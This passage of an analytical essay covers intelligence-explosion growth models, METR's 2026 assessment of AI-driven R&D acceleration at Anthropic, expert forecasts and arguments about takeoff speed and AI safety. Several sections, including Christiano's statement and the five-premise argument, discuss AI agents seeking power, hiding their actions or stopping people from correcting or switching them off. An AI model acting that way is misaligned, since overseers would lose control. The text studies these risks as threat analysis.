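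So a takeoff can meet the condition without being sudden. This also weakens Yudkowsky's argument that self-improvement must either die out or explode. Growth is exactly steady only if r is exactly 1, but a fairly wide range of values around 1 gives growth that people would experience as gradual for years.

The starting pace matters as much as r. If the first doubling took two weeks instead of six months, five doublings would take about six weeks at r = 2 and about 20 weeks at r = 0.7. In the slower case, software would improve 32-fold in under five months even though each doubling took longer than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a related point using a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. When that number exceeds 1, the effects of each improvement compound. An AI industry can reach that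 point before anyone sees progress accelerate, and it can also progress rapidly without reaching it.

A very fast start is conceivable because full automation could greatly enlarge the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that AI with expert research skills would cost no more to run than today's models, and the workforce would grow less abruptly if AI took over research one task at a time. Davidson and Houlden's fuller 2025 model, *How quick and big would a software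 intelligence explosion be?*, treats the initial speed-up separately from r.

Even for a given r and starting pace, the speed of the takeoff depends on λ. Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from earlier research, which makes r about 1.39, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace of software progress. Progress then becomes ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, follows the usual assumption that λ is at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate effort and have to coordinate. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ = 1 and about 44 months if λ = 0.5.

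### Estimates of r

To estimate r from past progress, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) finds that AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed set of tasks, while research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an estimated r of 1.07.

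Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used the same kind of ratio in their 2025 paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, comparing doubling times in particular fields with the growth of inputs. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied computer chess in 2024. Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for several fields in 2025, measuring research effort by the number of people who had published papers in each field. Tadepalli collects these results alongside his own.

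| Study | Evidence | Central estimate | Range or interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | doubling times by field | none listed | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | efficiency at fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

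Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but only the interval for language models lies entirely above it. The studies cover years when companies bought far more chips, and some of the progress that researchers attribute to human effort may have required those chips. Chan and colleagues note that this would make r look higher than it would be on fixed hardware. But most estimates also leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training, which would make r look lower.

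The choice of efficiency measure can greatly change the estimate of r. Tadepalli's 0.92 pools four estimates. His preferred one tracks the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware. By that measure, AI became 3.2 times as efficient per year, which by itself would put r at about 1.4. Another estimate comes from researchers who retrained older models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of the scale of training. Used alone, the 2.6-fold figure would put r at about 0.1. That is probably too low, because a company that already owns many chips can also use innovations that work only at large scale. Still, the central estimate of 1.07 means little, because the estimates behind it imply values of r from well below 1 to well above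 it.

### Being able to do more tasks

Tadepalli also objects to treating research as a single quantity. In the usual model, enough first-year computer science students can replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. He separates *efficiency* (how much work AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform) from *capability* (the share of research tasks it can perform at all). An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit progress, and improving capability alone just spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

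The 1.07 in the table is Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency returns. To estimate capability returns, he uses the *time horizon* measured for each model by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. He infers from the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. His central estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

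That figure is less reliable than the one for efficiency. It assumes that tasks in METR's test are similar in length to tasks in AI research, and that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. A system could achieve this and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

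Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain number from a range of plausible values. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them, while in another 37 percent only efficiency fell short. He says the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose and on past data. The simulations are more useful for showing that efficiency progress is the most important thing to measure. No simulation produced an explosion when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of its range, but 85 percent did when it was in the fastest fifth.

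### The condition before full automation

The derivation above assumes that AI does all the research, which it does not yet do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that also applies while people and AI share the work. Progress is self-sustaining, in the paper's terms, if it keeps accelerating with no growth in the number of researchers or chips.

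Their model has two feedback loops. Better algorithms make the next algorithms easier or harder to find, and they also make AI more capable, which speeds up research. The strength of each link in a loop is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. A loop's strength is the product of its elasticities, and progress accelerates if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1. Under full automation, these strengths are 1 − β and λ, so the condition again becomes r > 1. With partial automation, the loop through AI capability is weaker.

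Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI tests. They calculate that a one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate the current effect at about 9 percent, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. The effect has been growing, so they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. In a short note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot exclude a long and rapid acceleration.

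The gap between 9 and 15 percent is therefore weak evidence about when an acceleration might begin, though some evidence that none was under way when Cunningham and colleagues wrote. They add that AI might become much better at optimising algorithms without improving as much at other economically valuable work. Training data could produce such a split, because an AI that tests changes to code gets a clear result almost at once, whereas one that works on biology may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. An acceleration confined to AI research would fall short of the superintelligence that most foom scenarios involve.

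### Scarce computing power

The most serious objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI research needs computing power as well as ideas. Companies use a large part of their chips to test whether new methods work. A million automated researchers would propose many experiments, but if they had to wait for the same chips to run them, most of the extra labour would be useless.

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Suppose research depends equally on labour and computing power at the start, and the number of chips is fixed. If the elasticity is 0.5, even unlimited labour can at most double research output. If it is zero, more labour adds nothing. If it is 2, output can keep rising without limit as labour grows.

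Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity by fitting two versions of a standard economic model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two versions gave very different estimates. Tadepalli reports that at one extreme, a company must use the inputs in fixed proportions, and at the other, it can readily replace one input with the other.

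The disagreement is over how large experiments need to be. Chan and colleagues read the available data as ruling out a software intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms would not solve this problem by themselves. They reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, but they also make the final training run more powerful for the same compute. If a useful experiment has to be, say, a hundredth of the size of that run, a company can run no more experiments than before with the same compute.

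Defenders of the explosion scenario reply that experiments need not grow this way. Researchers already predict how large models will perform by extrapolating from very small ones, and automated researchers might become better at this. They might also choose their experiments more carefully, favour methods that use fewer chips, or find improvements that need no experiment. But the value of some innovations becomes clear only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains with a lot of computing power than with a little, so a laboratory that tested only small models could easily have underrated it.

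Whitfill and Wu's data cannot settle the question, since the two versions of their model give conflicting results for the same companies. The estimate has to describe a company with a vast supply of expert labour and a fixed stock of chips, and none of those companies has been in that situation. The obvious next step is to run experiments, as Ho and Whitfill recommend in their 2025 paper, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Tadepalli's result doesn't settle the question either, because his model includes the chips that run automated researchers but leaves out those that run their experiments. His finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck holds only if experiments don't limit progress more.

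### Tasks that resist automation

Research could also slow down because people still have to do part of it. If AI makes 90 percent of the tasks almost instant, everyone can move to the remaining 10 percent, which then have ten times as many people working on them. If every piece of research needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, output can rise at most tenfold. But if extra work on some tasks can partly make up for a lack of work on others, the limit is higher. It is about 370-fold with Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, provided the company can run enough AI to reach it.

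The usual reply is that the remaining share of human tasks will keep shrinking. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. In one simulation, complete automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to infinite output within six years. In that model, a growing economy also funds further research, so the process is broader than a software explosion on fixed chips. Six years would leave institutions some time to respond, although most of the growth would come near the end.

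Whether automation will be quick enough is an empirical question, and nobody knows which tasks will be automated last. A common guess is judging well which research directions to pursue. A company could rely on human experts for this at first, but if one person had to approve every important experiment, a much larger automated workforce would soon be waiting for that person's decisions.

### Training time and physical limits

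Training a leading model can take three months or more. If every improvement required a new model, the research feedback loop could run at most about four times a year, however clever the researchers became. Ord calls the time each loop takes the *generation time*. He shows that progress can reach infinity on a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the generation time has any minimum, progress can still be faster than exponential, but it stays finite at every date, unlike in the simple equation.

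In the worked example, at r = 2, the fourth and fifth doublings take less than three months each. If long training runs made every doubling take at least three months, the first five would take 19 months instead of 17, and the next five would take 15 months instead of three. Long training runs would therefore do little to slow the early part of an explosion but could prevent its most extreme phase.

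Developers can work around the delay by training an existing model further instead of starting again, giving it better tools, or using more efficient training to reach a given ability sooner. A single generation might also bring several doublings. Ord expects that the fastest loops, such as an AI improving the software around itself, would soon stop producing gains unless the underlying model also changed. How much developers can achieve between full training runs is still unclear.

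Software must eventually run into physical limits too. A chip can perform only so many operations per second, and each task requires some minimum number of operations. Since r must fall below 1 as software approaches these limits, every software explosion ends. Ord lists other ceilings that may come earlier, including the limits of neural networks as a method and of the available training data. Proponents reply that a very large change could still happen before software reaches a ceiling. The human brain shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible on about 20 watts, but it is little evidence of how close today's chips can come to the best possible software.

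A measurement of r above 1 today also would not show how far an explosion would go, because r could change as soon as the software moved beyond the range of the data. Ord describes one plausible course in which growth is exponential at first, speeds up as AI takes over the research, settles at a much faster exponential rate once the generation time can fall no further, and eventually levels off. He warns that AI research could be dangerous even if growth did not keep accelerating. If AI made progress ten times as fast and kept it at that speed, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

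## What has been measured and what experts now expect

Most estimates of how fast AI could improve itself rest on public data, because the leading companies keep their unreleased models and research records private. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR's staff examine many of its research records. The resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the best evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI research, although Anthropic removed much of the information others would need to check it.

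### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied data on unreleased models, training methods, computing power, headcount and employees' use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

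METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR called it highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the project's staff came to hold this view, but some disagreement remained.

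The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure depends on which models are compared. Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to its inclusion of new, unreleased models. Bot Mutiny adds that other choices of method gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the factor fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

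METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent acceleration. The other is that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case Anthropic's scores are the better guide to real ability. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A company that starts slowly and then catches up will show an acceleration even if the industry as a whole does not.

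The estimate may also be too low. Some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. But the index consists of tasks with checkable answers, and models may be improving faster at those than at the vaguer parts of a researcher's job.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the overall pace has doubled, that share means AI multiplies it by about 1.7 and everything else by about 1.2. The 80 percent is a judgment because there is no identical company doing the same research without AI to compare with Anthropic.

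Employees told METR that AI still speeds up research mainly by working alongside people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He added that METR thought development could, by default, accelerate further.

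Employees' estimates of their own productivity are far higher. In interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system, people who used the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

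Others had made this complaint before. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, its wording and the trouble people have in judging such effects. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* raised similar doubts about a survey that had reported a fourfold productivity gain, asking what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

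Even so, a twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be true. If extra labour can at most double research output on a fixed stock of chips, as happens with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, then twelve times as much labour raises output only about 1.85 times. In that case, Anthropic would already be close to the limit. If labour replaces chips more easily, either the employees are exaggerating or the company should be moving faster than METR found.

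METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is directly relevant to the objection that automated researchers would end up waiting for chips. But METR revised its understanding of the bottlenecks several times as new information came in, and has little confidence in its current view.

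### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could publish its broad conclusions, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material. METR's findings did depend on it. The full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

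McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would give others "a roadmap", which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. The argument is reasonable, but the company also has a commercial interest in secrecy and was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

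### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety rules, includes an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as substantial but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR, which also read the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

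METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. In November, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, went further and said that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

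If the threshold is a factor of two, whether Anthropic has crossed it may depend on what the company counts. METR estimates the whole speed-up at about two, but the part due to AI is only about 1.7. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against the policy. Based on the outside evidence, a crossing by July was possible and a crossing by October was somewhat more likely than not.

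### The companies' own measures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that each of the company's engineers was contributing eight times as much code per day as before AI tools became common. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its products and systems. On the hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent.

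Anthropic also gives each new model some training code and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The gain is impressive, but a program can measure success on this task almost at once. Tom's Hardware points out that all these figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic released them days after filing to go public.

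Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thinks the code figures imply more than Anthropic's caution suggests. Kwa (2026) finds that if the extra code is as good and as concise as the old code, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output under every standard economic model he tried. For example, if coding and other work multiply together and coding makes up a third of research, an eightfold increase in code raises output by a factor of two, the cube root of eight. The result depends mostly on the assumption about quality, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

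Anthropic later tried to measure automation more directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The size of the increase depends heavily on what the raters count as leading. A company could also automate a quarter of its tasks without automating the ones that limit its progress.

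In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People direct the system and still choose the research priorities. This fits METR's picture of Anthropic, where AI does a growing amount of the work but people decide what is worth doing. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

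### Telling a faster pace from an explosion

Before METR's report, much of the argument was about one model, Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on the blog forecastingaifutures, calculated that it represented more than eight months of ordinary progress in the two months after Opus 4.6. By Anthropic's own figures, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend line that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. But Opus 4.7, a less capable model that Anthropic released later, was only about one point above that line.

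Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought it was too early to tell, since Mythos was a single data point and extra computing power might explain its results. The technology writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical, arguing in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that results on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat. METR's unreleased models weaken the objection that the evidence for acceleration rests on Mythos alone, and even Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a single step up. The unreleased models don't answer Naam's objection, because AECI measures performance on tests, not finished research.

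Todd's revenue figures also show how a change in the mix of companies can look like acceleration. The combined revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total rose, without either company needing to speed up.

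Even if METR is right and Anthropic's pace has doubled, that is still some way from an intelligence explosion, in which the pace would keep rising. A pace that doubles once and then stays there gives two years of progress every year. The table compares that steady pace with one that starts at twice the old pace and doubles every year. The entries are years of progress at the old pace.

| Time since the pace first doubled | Pace stays the same | Pace doubles every year |
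|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 8.7 |
| 3 years | 6.0 | 20.2 |

After six months the two cases are hard to tell apart. The average pace is 2.0 in one and 2.4 in the other, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 contains both. After two years the difference is obvious. One measurement of the current speed therefore can't confirm an explosion or rule out the start of one. METR or someone else would have to measure the multiplier again to see whether it is still rising.

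Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, tests for acceleration by fitting several curves to past results and checking which best predicts results it has held back. The curves include a straight line and a hyperbola, which bends upward ever more steeply. Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People invented that technique, and a new method can raise the pace once without any feedback loop, so acceleration alone does not show that AI is speeding up its own development.

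The evidence for a loop would be stronger if progress kept speeding up over several generations of models while the number of researchers and chips stayed roughly constant, or at least grew no faster than before. METR has done part of this check by ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration so far. The evidence would also be stronger if the acceleration showed up in results that nobody designed as a test, such as research findings that other scientists use.

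Foom would require a takeoff that was also sudden and local. METR studied only one company, so its results are little help in judging whether a takeoff would be local. If Anthropic moves at 1.9 times the old pace and the industry at 1.4, then each year Anthropic gains on the others by about half a year of progress at the old pace. That would be a valuable commercial lead, but nowhere near outgrowing everyone else combined. In a local takeoff, the gap would widen faster and faster, probably between models that the public cannot see.

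### What AI researchers told interviewers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them about what they expected. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics, including five doctoral students. The others came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

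Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path towards it, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research projects by itself. Their predictions diverged after that point. Researchers at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did, and the group disagreed widely about dates.

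These numbers are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Fewer than one in seven of those invited took part. Seven participants came from searches for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so people who already found the subject important were probably over-represented. The interviewers did ask participants to recommend people who disagreed with them, which should have reduced this bias somewhat.

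The wording matters even more. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, with "exponential growth in AI capabilities" and eventually no need for people. Someone could expect an explosion in this sense and still think it would take 20 years. The interviewers also defined automated AI research broadly, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to building leading models, which a good coding assistant arguably does already. All but two participants were willing to discuss an explosion as the natural result of automating research, but that doesn't mean they predicted foom.

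Their expectations about model releases are already relevant to METR's findings. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half thought companies would keep research-capable models for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The main reasons they gave for keeping models internal were competitive advantage and the shortage of chips. One startup founder disagreed, arguing that companies need revenue to satisfy investors and that holding a model back is expensive. A year later, much of Anthropic's measured acceleration came from unreleased models it had built over the previous six months. Companies may still release such models later, but outsiders were judging the pace of progress from outdated information.

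### How forecasters reacted to METR

The assessment surprised people who had studied the question. METR's researchers had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because research gets harder and depends on growing amounts of computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. METR's central estimate is well above that range, though METR still considers 1.3 possible.

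Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's automation data that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. This is a simple projection from a short data series. The share of automated work must level off at or below 100 percent, and its early growth is weak evidence of how long the last and hardest tasks will take to automate.

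Mowshowitz was not much surprised. He considers the result several months ahead of *AI 2027* and thinks a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until AI can do all the research. The comparison with the scenario is shakier than it looks, because the scenario's multipliers, 1.5 in early 2026 and three by January 2027, apply only to algorithmic progress, whereas METR's factor of two covers all progress, including the part that comes from more chips. If chips provided half of the earlier progress and that half has not sped up, software must now be improving three times as fast for the total to double. If we take out METR's guess for causes other than AI, AI is multiplying software progress by a little over two. That is roughly on the scenario's schedule, but the uncertainty is large enough that Anthropic could be several months ahead or behind.

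### What Christiano changed his mind about

Paul Christiano, the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, now thinks an intelligence explosion could come very soon. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, two months before METR's report. Explaining his decision in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that recent developments in AI and the continued difficulty of alignment had persuaded him that a rapid acceleration might very soon lead to a permanent loss of human control.

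OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano called his own forecast extremely uncertain and said it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. He therefore considers an explosion within a year possible but does not expect one. He said the evidence is also very uncertain but suggests that the feedback might overcome diminishing returns and limited computing power. If it does, the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since researchers invented the transformer, which is close to 20 times the average pace of that decade. He believes this would produce superintelligence.

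His second concern is that companies train AI agents by rewarding success, which he thinks could lead some agents to seek power or hide their actions in pursuit of goals that were only correlated with reward during training. If people built superintelligence without much better alignment, he would expect them to lose control of it permanently, and most people could die.

Christiano put the overall risk of losing control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. These are not his probabilities of an explosion, which could happen without a loss of control. He offered the figures as a rough expression of belief and said they were not based on a precise model.

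His predicted dates and how urgent he considers the danger have clearly changed, but he did not say that he had changed his mind about continuity, and nothing in the statement requires it. In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, he already described AI research whose speed doubles at ever shorter intervals and gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He denied that the explosion would come before weaker AI was widely useful, and coding agents have so far fitted that view.

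Christiano's forecast that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one year is harder to defend. If full automation came in 2027 and superintelligence six months later, the slower doubling would hardly have time to happen first. He does not mention that forecast in the statement. It could still come true if full automation takes several years, or if superintelligent AI takes a long time to change the physical economy. But on his shortest timeline, the takeoff would seem sudden to most people outside the AI companies, even though those inside would see AI research speed up gradually.

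## The argument from a sudden takeoff to a dedicated safety movement

If AI could go from automating all AI research to superintelligence in six months, as Christiano now thinks possible, people who began work on alignment at the start of those six months would probably finish too late. The oldest argument for a dedicated safety movement starts from this problem. Its supporters have seldom set it out step by step, but it comes to five premises:

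1. Takeoff is sudden. AI goes from human level to far beyond it within days or months.
2. Takeoff is local. One project outgrows the rest of the world combined, so its failure is everyone's failure.
3. Nobody can undo the failure. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would stop people from correcting it or switching it off.
4. Companies, courts and regulators act only after they have seen harm.
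5. The research needed to align such a system takes longer than the takeoff, but people can start it beforehand.

Some people must therefore do the research early, for reasons other than profit or public alarm, because neither will be a strong enough motive before the takeoff begins.

The conclusion is much weaker without any one of these premises. In a gradual takeoff, people could start the research when they saw trouble coming. If no project could outgrow the rest, other companies and governments might contain one project's mistake. If people could undo a failure, they could also learn from it, though whether there is only one chance is a large, separate dispute. If companies and regulators acted before harm occurred, they would pay for the research themselves. And if nobody can do useful research before the takeoff, starting early would waste effort.

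The list also leaves out the assumption that an AI built without special care would probably have the wrong goals. Someone who thought any superintelligence would be kind could accept all five premises and still want to build one as fast as possible.

### Who held which premise

Yudkowsky held all five. His 2008 posts argue that takeoff would be sudden and local. In a book chapter on AI and global risk published that year, he argued that people could not count on warning far in advance, that the mathematics of a safe AI would take years to develop, and that it had to exist before general AI did.

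Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, made a more cautious case in their 2012 paper *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They saw a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and a good chance that an intelligence explosion would follow, which could destroy everything people value if nobody controlled it. They wanted safety research to move ahead of research on AI capabilities. That advice is about which research finishes first, so it would make sense even if the takeoff lasted for years.

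In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated speed and locality as separate questions but argued that a faster takeoff makes it more likely that one project gains a decisive strategic advantage. He wrote that humanity's fate in a fast takeoff would depend on preparations already made, while a slow takeoff would leave time to train experts and build new institutions. Hanson complained that the book "basically just assumes" foom. This is somewhat unfair, since Bostrom does argue about how hard AI would be to improve, though he had little data.

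### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson agreed that foom would be a good reason to start work on AI risk early, but he thought it was unlikely. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that such work had become "something of an industry" since his debate with Yudkowsky, but that he could find almost no recent discussion of how likely foom was.

Hanson compared AI systems to organisations. Firms, cities and nations are more powerful and, in his view, smarter than most individuals, but they mostly stay under control, and none has destroyed the world. Outsiders control them through law, competition, social norms and politics, without approving each action or understanding every motive. If an organisation harms people, they can take it to court, stop dealing with it, or join a political coalition against it. Hanson saw no obvious reason why the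 same methods would fail with AI. Since people knew so little about how future systems would work, he thought society should mostly wait and deal with problems as they came up.

Foom would be an exception. Hanson described a small team, with an AI whose resources are tiny on a global scale, finding a big improvement in the system's design that helps it find several more. Within hours to months, the AI is better than the rest of the world put together at one crucial task, such as stealing resources or making itself smarter. Either ability would let it grow until it had effectively taken over the world. He compared its advantage to that of the first team to build an atomic bomb, if that team could also have used it to conquer the world. Law and social norms might not restrain such a system, so safety would depend much more on its initial design.

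Hanson stressed that the argument depends on believing that a team that starts small could quickly become better at improving its AI than everyone else combined, including other teams doing the same work. Expecting very smart machines soon, or much faster growth for the world as a whole, is not enough.

The post claims that a real chance of foom soon would justify early effort by society as a whole, and that little else would. The only other motive Hanson took seriously was a wish to keep all future generations under the control of the present one. He pointed out that every generation so far has slowly lost control of the world to its successors, despite wills and contracts, and he thought preventing this would be very hard and not obviously worth doing.

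The claim about foom is the stronger of the two, if early work can achieve something. The claim that little else matters depends on the comparison with organisations, which is weakened by the fact that firms and governments consist of people, who need other people and can refuse orders. Hanson's methods also work only while those outside an organisation are collectively stronger than it is. He discussed a single AI that outgrows everyone, but said much less about many AI systems that together outgrow humanity.

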